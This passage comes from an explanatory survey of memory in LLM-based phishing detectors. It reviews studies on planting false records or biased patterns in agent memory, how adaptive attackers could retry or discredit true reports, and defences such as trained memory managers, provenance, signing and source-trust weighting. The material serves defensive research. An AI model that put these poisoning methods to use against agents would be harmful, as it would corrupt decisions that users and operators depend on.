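Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, did measure the effect on answers. They stored false information in the memory of a question-answering agent, then asked it 266 unaltered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. The table shows how many answers differed from those the agent gave with a clean memory.

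| Model | Cybersecurity | Machine learning | Networking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.7% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.6% | 4.5% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3 14B | 34.5% | 17.3% | 18.4% |

These percentages correspond to 83 changed answers out of 1,064, or 7.8 percent. (The paper's text gives 82, which doesn't match its percentage.) The measure counts every change, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The researchers didn't report how often answers change when the same model is simply run again.

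GPT-5.4 Mini changed one answer in 266 when false information was planted in its memory, but this result may not extend to less familiar material. These were textbook questions, and the model could already recognize the false information as false. With a clean memory, it had answered about 99 percent correctly on two of the three subjects. In Hassell and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 did far worse when persuasive but misleading critiques accompanied less familiar medical statements.

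A phishing detector is probably closer to the second situation. A model's training can't establish whether a page that went online this morning is malicious, so the detector has less basis for rejecting a false record. Fresh evidence from the page can provide that basis, but only if the agent gathers it.

A planted pattern can also influence an agent without any false statement, so checking each record for accuracy wouldn't reveal it. Sakib and Das showed their agent five example questions whose correct answer was always option C. This raised the share of cybersecurity questions on which Phi-3 chose C from 13.8 to 22.4 percent, but had little or no effect on most other combinations of model and subject. Sakib and Das call their attacks basic and expect that stronger, adaptive ones may be needed to expose the full weakness.

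### Accepting real changes and refusing false ones

An agent that never changed its memory would avoid planted cases but also miss real changes. If a shop moves to a new payment company, the agent should update its record, but it should keep the old one if an attacker falsely claims that the shop has moved. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, point out that most earlier research tested these abilities separately. A system can pass a test of real changes by recording everything, or a test of attacks by never revising anything.

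The personal assistants in this study remember facts about their users. A separate language model, the memory manager, reads each new input and decides whether to add, update or delete a record. It also chooses which records the assistant will see. Each record carries its source and date. When a fact changes, the manager should add the new fact and mark the old one as valid until the date of the change, because someone may still ask about the past.

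Accuracy alone is a poor measure of such a manager, since an assistant can give the right answer despite a bad memory. Zhao and colleagues therefore use evidence-conditioned accuracy, or ECA. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of correct, current records that a question requires, and $\mathcal{M}^{\mathrm{sel}}$ the records that the manager selects. Then

$$\mathrm{ECA}=\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer is correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\mathcal{C}\subseteq\mathcal{M}^{\mathrm{sel}}],$$

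which is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If the manager has failed to store the right records, the score is 0 whatever the answer. One manager counts as more robust than another only if it does at least as well on ordinary inputs, changed facts and attacks, and better on at least one of them.

To train a manager, the researchers took 41 turns of one conversation and inserted many different changes, attacks and ordinary remarks. They discarded insertions that the manager could have classified by superficial clues such as length or certain words. This produced 400 training episodes for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table compares the trained model with the same model before this training and with two existing memory systems, Mem0 and A-Mem. The last column shows the share of attacked questions for which a planted record reached the assistant.

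| Manager | ECA, ordinary | ECA, changed facts | ECA, attacks | Planted record selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 92.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 2.1% | 70.2% |
| A-Mem | 50.3% | 11.2% | 0% | 100% |
| After training | 57.3% | 28.5% | 34.0% | 59.6% |

A-MemGuard, a defence designed for planted records, raised ECA on attacks to 21.3 percent by dropping records that looked inconsistent with the others. Some of the dropped records were valid, and its score on ordinary inputs fell to 33.3 percent. Only the trained manager improved on all three kinds of input, so a manager that can tell a change from an attack can avoid this trade-off.

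It still failed more often than it succeeded on both changes and attacks. The test contained only 47 attacked questions, and a planted record got through on 28 of them (59.6 percent). The lead over A-MemGuard on attacks is just six questions.

A-Mem passed a planted record to the assistant on every attacked question, yet the assistant answered 66 percent of them correctly. The 48 percent in *MemoryGraft* measures retrieval, so it may overstate the harm to the agent's decisions.

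These tests used an attack fixed in advance, but a real attacker could keep trying. If a manager refuses 80 percent of false changes and attempts are independent, ten attempts give the attacker an 89 percent chance of getting at least one record accepted. That record then stays in memory after the attacker stops. An attacker who saw which attempts succeeded could also make later ones look more like genuine changes, much as Tan and colleagues' phishing emails came to resemble routine business.

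Applying this defence to phishing detection raises another difficulty, because a phishing detector has no trusted speaker. Zhao and colleagues define a genuine change as one that speakers report about themselves, while attacks arrive in text that the user didn't write, such as web pages and search results, so the source of an input is a strong clue to whether a change is genuine. But everything a phishing detector reads about a shop's new payment company may come from the shop or from someone impersonating it.

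One additional test, FactConsolidation, suggests that the trained manager depends heavily on such reports. In this test, a later fact replaces an earlier one without any announcement. The trained manager's ECA was 28.0 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for Mem0, which routinely updates its records. A detector that had to notice unannounced changes could perform much worse with the more cautious manager.

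### Recording where each case came from

CBR researchers call the history of a case its provenance. This covers outside sources, the circumstances in which someone recorded the case, and the older cases from which the system derived it. Leake and Whitehead mention a study of naval repair work in which experts wanted to know which sailor had recorded a problem before they relied on the record. A workshop at ICCBR (2010), the field's international conference, proposed using provenance to decide which cases to trust, reuse and keep. Its organisers noted that the subject had received comparatively little attention.

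Leake and Whitehead tested how useful a simple record of a case's history is. Their system predicted house prices in Boston and the ages of abalone, a shellfish. It took the most similar stored case, adjusted its value for the difference in size, and stored the result as a new case. In the housing test, the error grew with the average number of adjustments between the stored cases and a known correct value.

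When someone corrected a case, the system could follow the links and recalculate the cases derived from it. This reduced the average error by 12 to 17 percent compared with correcting the single case alone. The history also helped to decide which cases to correct. When the simulated expert always corrected the case with the longest chain of adjustments, the error was 75 percent lower for abalone and 82 percent lower for houses than when the expert picked cases at random. The benefit was so large partly because the adjustments were crude, and Leake and Whitehead expect a smaller benefit in a system that adapts cases well.

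A chain of copied phishing verdicts becomes less reliable as it grows, although verdicts don't lose precision gradually as prices do. If each new page has a 2 percent chance of differing from the previous one in a way that matters, a verdict copied ten times has about an 18 percent chance of being wrong. An operator could therefore use the length of the chain to decide which pages to investigate again, even without a complaint.

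Links between verdicts matter even more once someone reports a page. In the invented campaign where an agent lets through 20 copies of a page a day, it clears about 160 before the first report. If it stored each verdict, correcting the reported page's record leaves about 159 false ones, which would easily outvote it. If the agent also recorded which verdicts it copied from which, it could find the others and withdraw them together.

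Provenance can also help keep planted cases out. Srivastava and He suggest that an agent should digitally sign the record of each task it has completed and validated, and ignore any unsigned record. They didn't test the idea. Signing would block records that someone else wrote, unless the attacker could get the agent to sign them. It wouldn't block honest mistakes, because the agent would also sign a wrong verdict on a well-disguised page. A detector therefore needs to record how it reached each verdict and whether an outside source has confirmed it, as well as who produced it.

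Attackers could also exploit automatic corrections. If one complaint is enough to withdraw 160 records, a false complaint could withdraw 160 correct ones. It would be safer to suspend use of the linked verdicts, reinvestigate a sample of the pages, and change the stored verdicts only if the new evidence supports the complaint.

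## Forgetting and updating: keeping memory current as attacks change

Provenance helps an operator find cases that were wrong from the start, but other cases were right when the agent stored them and became misleading when attackers changed their methods. To keep the memory current, the operator has to decide which old cases to delete, which new ones to look for, and when to change how the agent compares them.

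### Deleting cases without losing abilities

CBR researchers first studied deletion as a way to save time. Each extra case makes searching a little slower, and eventually the search costs more than the cases are worth. This is the utility problem. In 1990, Minton proposed a formula for deciding what a planning program should keep:

$$\text{utility}=(\text{frequency of use}\times\text{average saving})-\text{cost of matching}.$$

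The program deletes anything with a negative utility. Smyth and Keane objected in *Remembering To Forget* (1995) that this is safe only for a program that can also solve problems from scratch. Such a program gets slower when it deletes the wrong item, but a pure case-based system permanently loses the ability to solve some problems. An LLM agent is in between. It can investigate any page from scratch, but MemoPhishAgent caught far fewer phishing pages that way, so deleting a case can also lead to wrong verdicts.

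Smyth and Keane wanted to measure what each case contributes. Let $C$ be the case base, and let $\mathrm{Adaptable}(c,c')$ mean that the system can solve the problem in $c'$ by adapting case $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(c)=\{c'\in C:\mathrm{Adaptable}(c,c')\},$$

$$\mathrm{Reachable}(c)=\{c'\in C:\mathrm{Adaptable}(c',c)\}.$$

Coverage is the set of problems that a case can solve, and reachability is the set of cases that can solve a given problem. Nobody can list all future problems, so the definitions use the stored cases as a sample of them. They lead to four categories:

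- A *pivotal* case is one that no other case can solve, so $\mathrm{Reachable}(c)=\{c\}$.
- An *auxiliary* case adds nothing, because some other case that can solve it covers everything it covers and more.
- *Support* cases form a group with identical coverage, so the system needs only one of them.
- A *spanning* case links areas that other cases already cover, and becomes necessary only if one of those cases goes.

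The footprint deletion policy removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases from the largest group, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases last. A variant uses Minton's formula to choose which case to remove within a category.

They tested footprint deletion on a program that valued houses. The program started with 50 cases, which could solve all 160 test problems, and then learned from those problems while keeping at most 75 cases. With footprint deletion, it could still solve every problem at the end. Random deletion reduced its ability to 86 percent of the original level. Minton's formula, which deletes the least useful cases, did worse, reducing it to 80 percent.

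Of the original 50 cases, 20 were pivotal, five were auxiliary, and 25 were support cases in seven groups. The program needed only 27 of them, the 20 pivotal cases and one from each support group. When Smyth and Keane set the limit just above 25 cases, footprint deletion preserved about 90 percent of the program's ability, compared with about 60 percent for the other two policies.

### Six cases and a rare attack

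Many programs simply delete whatever they have gone longest without using. Suppose a phishing detector has these six cases, all invented:

| Case | Attack | Covers | Category | Last used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fake Apple sign-in page | A, B, C | Pivotal | 1 day ago |
| B | The same page in French | B | Auxiliary | 2 days ago |
| C | The same page behind a link shortener | C | Auxiliary | 3 days ago |
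| D | Fake delivery fee | D, E | Support | 6 days ago |
| E | Fake delivery fee, another courier | D, E | Support | 9 days ago |
| F | Fake job offer asking for a passport scan | F | Pivotal | 80 days ago |

If the detector has to delete one case, deleting by last use removes F, the only case that covers the fake job offer. Footprint deletion removes B or C and loses no coverage. If the detector has to delete three, deleting by last use removes F, E and D and leaves three versions of the Apple page. Footprint deletion removes B, C and either D or E, and the remaining three cases still cover all six attacks.

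An average can hide the loss of F. In the most severe version of MemoPhishAgent's pruning test, which also deleted entries based on when they were last used, recall fell by only two points. That is about 11 more missed pages out of 516 phishing pages, which could include every example of a rare attack.

Footprint deletion also has weaknesses against attackers. Smyth and Keane state that it works only if the stored cases are a good sample of future problems, and attackers have a strong incentive to send problems unlike those cases. Coverage also measures only the problems that a case helps solve correctly. If criminals begin to copy a shop page that was cleared earlier, the stored case still covers all the honest shops it covered before, so its rating doesn't change.

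An isolated false case also counts as pivotal, so the policy deletes it last. An attacker could exploit this by submitting hundreds of pages that resemble nothing else. If the agent stored them, each would count as pivotal, and the policy would delete useful support cases to make room.

### A spam filter that kept up for a year

The closest historical test of CBR against real opponents is ECUE (Email Classification Using Examples), a spam filter that researchers in Dublin developed between 2004 and 2006. ECUE had to keep up with a year of email from spammers who were changing their messages to get past filters. *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift* (Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal, 2006) describes how ECUE worked.

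ECUE starts with a person's own spam and legitimate email. It removes any case that causes other cases to be misclassified, a harm that coverage doesn't measure. It classifies each new email by a weighted vote of the three most similar cases, with closer cases counting for more. Each day it adds the emails it got wrong, and each month it reselects the features it uses to compare emails.

The researchers tested ECUE on two collections of 10,000 emails. The first 1,000 in each formed the initial case base, and ECUE classified the rest in date order. They compared it with a sliding window, which replaced all the training emails each month with 1,000 recent ones. They also compared it with an ensemble, which combined the votes of several case-based classifiers, each built from a different period's email.

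The average error below is the mean of the other two rates. A plain error rate would mostly reflect missed spam, because there was much more spam than legitimate email.

| Collection and method | Average error | Legitimate email blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ECUE | 5.6% | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| 1, best ensemble | 7.0% | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| 1, sliding window | 13.4% | 24.7% | 2.2% |
| 2, ECUE | 6.1% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
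| 2, best ensemble | 7.5% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| 2, sliding window | 13.9% | 18.5% | 9.2% |

Delany and colleagues also ran ECUE and the ensemble without updates, but they show those results only in monthly charts for the second collection. In those charts, updating clearly helped both methods. The difference in average error between ECUE and the best ensemble was not statistically significant, but ECUE was simpler to maintain.

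The ensembles could be made more cautious about blocking legitimate email. In the second collection, a cautious ensemble blocked 0.6 percent of it, compared with 2.3 percent for a cautious ECUE. But the ensemble's average error was 19.2 percent, which means it missed about 38 percent of the spam, while ECUE missed about 12 percent.

The sliding window forgets fastest, and its average error was more than twice ECUE's. Losing old emails may explain part of that, but the window was also updated monthly instead of daily and did not treat misclassified emails differently from others. The ensembles allow a cleaner comparison, in which recent performance was a better guide than age to which classifiers to drop. Dropping the oldest classifier gave average errors of 10.6 and 8.7 percent, while dropping those that did worse than average on recent email gave 7.0 and 7.5 percent.

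ECUE had two advantages that a phishing detector lacks. The spammers were trying to evade filters in general, and probably none of them knew about ECUE. It also received the correct label for each email within a day, because people usually recognise spam in their inbox.

### When the features go stale

Adding new cases doesn't help if the features the system compares don't distinguish them from old ones. Suppose a filter compares emails by whether they contain the words "pills", "refinance" and "meeting". Spammers then start inviting people to a "meeting" about their cryptocurrency "wallet". The filter doesn't check for "wallet", so when the user marks one of these emails as spam, the filter stores it with the same description as a colleague's invitation but the opposite label. Storing a hundred more of these emails would only make the filter block real invitations.

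The filter needs to add "wallet" to its list of words. Delany and colleagues select features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$\mathrm{IG}(F)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid F).$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $F$ is the feature, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If "wallet" appears in 20 of 50 recent spam emails and in none of 50 recent legitimate ones, knowing whether an email contains the word reduces uncertainty about its label from 1 bit to 0.76, a gain of 0.24. If "pills" now appears in one spam email and one legitimate one, its gain is zero and the filter can drop it.

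An LLM agent that uses a fixed embedding has no list of words to revise. An operator could do something similar in three ways:

1. *Change the weights.* The agent can compare pages with $E(q)^{\top}W\,E(P)$, where the operator re-estimates the matrix $W$ from recent confirmed verdicts. This is cheap, but no choice of $W$ can separate two pages with the same embedding.
2. *Change the description.* The operator can tell the model to include new facts, such as where a form sends its data, and describe every stored page again.
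3. *Change the embedding model.* The operator then has to recompute every stored embedding and choose a new similarity threshold.

Describing pages again is probably the closest match to ECUE's monthly step, because it can add information that was missing. But it requires the original pages, which MemoPhishAgent's records don't include, and a phishing page may have since gone offline. The agent would have to save a copy of each page when it first investigates it.

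*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) offers another reason to keep original records. It finds that agents often benefit from individual past episodes but don't reliably turn them into stable general lessons. Its results contradict the assumption behind many designs that each rewriting of memory is harmless at worst. It recommends keeping the episodes separate from the lessons a model draws from them.

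The operator could decide which facts to add by finding recent pages that have nearly identical embeddings but opposite confirmed verdicts, then checking how they differ. Dong and Shang's boundary entries do this for one group of cases at a time. Reselecting features would apply what the operator finds to the whole memory.

### Noticing a change and preparing for the next one

An operator also has to notice that the memory is out of date. Schack's dissertation, *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion* (2023), which includes joint work with David Leake, describes several ways to detect drift. Some methods track the error rate, while others compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of older ones. Copies of a familiar shop would show up mainly in the error rate, and measuring that requires confirmed verdicts.

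Even with reliable checks, detecting a rise in errors can be slow. Suppose an operator checks 100 random verdicts a week, and the error rate rises from 1 percent to 3 percent. The operator should then find about three errors a week instead of one, but even at the old rate, three or more would turn up by chance about one week in 12. After four weeks, the operator would expect 12 errors instead of four. At the old rate, 12 or more would turn up in only about one four-week period in 1,000, so the rise would be clear, but an attack campaign that lasts a week would already be over.

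Leake and Schack's predictive case discovery aims to prepare for change by requesting cases before the system needs them. For example, if a magazine recommends a new holiday destination, a travel adviser could collect trips to that area before customers ask for them. The method divides the possible problems into regions, predicts which region future problems will fall in, and requests a solution to a new problem there.

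The researchers tested a simple version on route planning. The program groups its past routes into eight clusters, picks a cluster at random, takes the route at its centre and changes one detail, such as the destination. It then requests a solution to the new problem. Each test used a random network of 100 places, ten of which travellers visited often, and a sequence of 1,000 or more journeys. They measured how many links the program had to add to an old route to fit the new journey, and compared this method with requesting random routes or none.

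When travel patterns were stable, cases needed the least adaptation with guided discovery and the most without any discovery. When the researchers abruptly changed which places were popular, the amount of adaptation needed rose more steeply with guided discovery than with random discovery, because the guided method had been collecting cases for the old pattern. The guided method began to recover after about 100 more journeys.

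An attacker can choose when and in what direction to make such a change, so a detector that prepares only for variations on recent attacks would be exposed in the same way. Preparing for some random cases as well would be a sensible precaution. Schack discusses opponents who change their behaviour on purpose, but the experiments didn't include such an opponent.

For phishing, an operator could have a program generate attacks, much as Tan and colleagues did with email. The program could copy shop pages that the agent has cleared, add a card form to each copy, and store the copies as phishing. The operator would know the correct labels without waiting for a victim. The stored examples would help only if real attackers made similar changes, and the agent would still need a description that includes the card form.

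### Memories that hold degrees of belief

An agent can keep a case but change how much it relies on it. *Belief Memory* (2026) explains why storing a single conclusion is risky. If an agent remembers that a tool failed, it is less likely to try the tool again, so it may never find out that the tool now works. An agent that remembers a shop as "harmless" may skip the check that would show otherwise. *Belief Memory* instead keeps several possible conclusions, each with a probability, and shows all of them to the agent.

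Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, estimate how likely each memory is to help with a particular task. Their system, BEAM, represents this estimate as a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, stand for evidence that the memory helps and evidence that it doesn't. With no evidence, both equal 1. The expected usefulness is

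$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

In a simple version that only counts results, a memory that has helped in its one attempt scores 2/3, while one that has helped 97 times in 100 scores 98/102, or 96 percent. A plain success rate would rank the first memory higher, at 100 percent against 97. BEAM instead uses a small trained model to predict $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the task and the memory, so the same memory can score well for one task and badly for another.

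To choose memories, the agent draws a random value from each memory's distribution and takes the highest. The values drawn for memories with little evidence vary widely, so the agent sometimes chooses them. In the simple version, a brand-new memory would beat the one with 97 successes about 4 percent of the time. This helps the agent discover useful new cases, but it also means the agent may choose planted ones.

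After each task, BEAM estimates what each memory contributed by running the task again without it. If $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $R^{-i}$ is the result without memory $i$, the contribution is

$$A_i=R-R^{-i}.$$

This works less well when several memories share a mistake. If five copies of a false verdict mislead the agent, removing any one leaves four, and the agent still fails. Each copy therefore gets a contribution of zero, the same as a memory that had no effect. BEAM also uses the overall result, so it lowers its estimate of all the memories involved, but this doesn't separate the memories that caused the failure from those that didn't.

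Xu and colleagues tested BEAM on five sets of questions covering mathematics, science, philosophy, general knowledge and coding. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it averaged 53.4 percent, compared with 49.5 for the best alternative memory method and 48.2 for no memory. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 54.6, 52.1 and 48.6 percent. The agent worked through each set in a fixed order and learned the right answer after each question. The answers to such questions don't change, so the test doesn't measure how quickly BEAM would stop relying on a memory that had become misleading.

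*BaRe-Mem* compares the value of outside advice with the value of thinking independently. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, studied a model that can consult six other models, whose reliability it learns from confirmed answers. Let $T$ be its trust in the best available advice, $\kappa$ its accuracy without advice, $\rho$ its accuracy with good advice, and $\delta$ the accuracy it loses to bad advice. It consults the others when

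$$T\rho+(1-T)(\kappa-\delta)\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

A detector could consult its old cases without always following them. In the earlier made-up example, it is 85 percent accurate when it judges afresh, 98 percent when it uses memory and finds good matches, and 40 percent when it uses memory against imitations. With those figures, it should use its memory only if $T$, the chance that a match is good rather than an imitation, is at least 78 percent.

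On the harder questions, Qwen3-14B answered 66.5 percent correctly by itself. When it always consulted its advisers, its accuracy fell from 69.8 to 50.6 percent as the share of misleading answers rose from none to nearly all. With BaRe-Mem it fell only from 76.1 to 68.6 percent, because the model consulted on 21 percent of the questions instead of 90 percent. Being able to ignore all the advice was essential. A version that had to consult every time, but gave more weight to reliable advisers, eventually did worse than the model alone.

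Feng and colleagues shuffled the questions and kept the share of misleading answers constant within each test. A patient attacker could instead give good advice until the model trusted the source, then start misleading it. A phishing attacker wouldn't need to wait, because a copied shop page would benefit from the trust the model had gained from past cases involving the real shop.

### Who is supplying the evidence?

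Updating beliefs is useful only if the system weights each piece of evidence appropriately. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, compared Bayesian updating with keeping the newest value. The two methods did about equally well on questions about ordinary conversations. Bayesian updating answered everything correctly on 48 artificial scenarios with changing or contradictory statements when it gave less weight to hesitant statements, while keeping the newest value scored 67 percent.

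In another 12 scenarios, the true statements were worded hesitantly and the false ones confidently. Bayesian updating got every one wrong, while keeping the newest value got 42 percent right. Attackers can write as confidently as they like, so this is the more realistic test for security work.

Singh therefore limits the weight of each statement according to its source, however confident it sounds. In a simulation, an attacker made 50 false statements through a source with a trust level of 0.2, against four true statements from trusted sources. The attack never succeeded, while it always succeeded against the three other methods. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. If there are two possible values and a source has trust $r$, each statement multiplies the odds of what it asserts by

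$$\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

At $r=0.2$ this is one quarter, so every additional false statement makes the attacker's claim less believable. But the rule treats true statements from that source the same way. When Singh sent genuine corrections through a source with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent. An attacker might discredit a true report by repeating it through a source the system distrusts. The defence also failed completely when the false statements came through a trusted tool, unless the system traced them to their original source.

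*When to Forget* (2026) scores each memory more simply, by how often tasks succeed when the agent uses it. After 10,000 tasks, every way of weighting the results gave the same score, because the memories' true success rates never changed. The paper notes that the choice of weighting matters when conditions change, which is the situation a detector faces.

The table compares how researchers tested these methods.

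| Work | Order of the test | Did an opponent adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Delany and colleagues (ECUE) | By date, over a year | Yes, to spam filters in general |
| Xu and colleagues (BEAM) | Fixed order, answers never change | No |
| Feng and colleagues (BaRe-Mem) | Shuffled | No, the share of bad advice was fixed |
| Singh | Artificial sequences of statements | No, the attacks were fixed |
| *When to Forget* | Long run with constant success rates | No |

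None of the newer methods was tested against an attacker who adapted over time. The 2006 spam filter is still the best evidence of how well a case-based memory works against real opponents, although the spammers were not targeting it.

### How fast should an agent forget?

Forgetting cases too quickly leaves an agent open to old attacks, while keeping them too long means it continues to use misleading ones. Schack's route-planning experiments show both problems. In one test, the popular places alternated between two sets. The first return to an earlier set hurt performance less than the original change had, which Schack attributes to the cases that the program had kept. That can't be the whole explanation, because the program had also kept cases for the other set, and the later return to that set still hurt performance. In another test, cases expired after 100 journeys, but the search ignored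 their age. Performance improved as the program gathered cases, then worsened as a growing share of the cases it retrieved were obsolete.

A simple score makes the trade-off visible. Suppose a detector gives each shop design a score $s$ for how reliably it indicates a harmless page. After each confirmed result $r$, which is 1 for harmless and 0 for phishing, it updates the score:

$$s\leftarrow\gamma s+(1-\gamma)r.$$

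A smaller $\gamma$ means faster forgetting. The table assumes that the score starts at 95 percent and that attackers then begin to copy the design. For comparison, the top row uses a plain average of 100 earlier results.

| Forgetting | Confirmed attacks before the score falls to 50% | Weight of an attack after 100 newer results |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 90 | 100% |
| Slow ($\gamma=0.99$) | 64 | 37% |
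| Fast ($\gamma=0.95$) | 13 | 0.6% |
| Very fast ($\gamma=0.9$) | 7 | 0.003% |

If victims report only 5 percent of attacks, 13 confirmed attacks mean about 260 in total. With fast forgetting, the attackers can stop, wait for 100 honest pages to restore the design's reputation, and attack again. No value of $\gamma$ solves both problems, because one number has to represent both how the design is being used now and whether anyone has ever abused it.

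Storing "harmless" verdicts and confirmed attacks separately would help. A detector could let the harmless verdicts expire quickly, since attackers copy the messages that receive them, and keep confirmed attacks much longer. This would gradually fill the memory with phishing cases and could cause more false alarms. Delany and colleagues gave each classifier in their ensembles equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails for a similar reason. The detector could reduce this problem by using old attacks only to trigger a fresh investigation, without counting them toward the verdict.

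Forgetting on a schedule also can't catch changes as they happen. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in a question and struggled to see when one change should invalidate related memories. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) goes further by changing databases without telling the agent, and compares the results with those from equally difficult tasks where nothing changed. That comparison would be useful in security tests too, because it separates the harm of outdated memory from the difficulty of the task.

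When new evidence replaces a memory, *PACMI* (2026) follows links to the memories that depend on it and marks them as doubtful. It keeps them because an outdated memory can still be useful. The method requires these links to exist already, and the paper doesn't study how to build them from plain text.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both retention and deletion reversible where possible. A phishing detector could do this by moving old cases to an archive that it doesn't search for everyday verdicts. If an attack like the fake job offer came back after 80 days, one confirmed example would be enough to find the old case and restore it.
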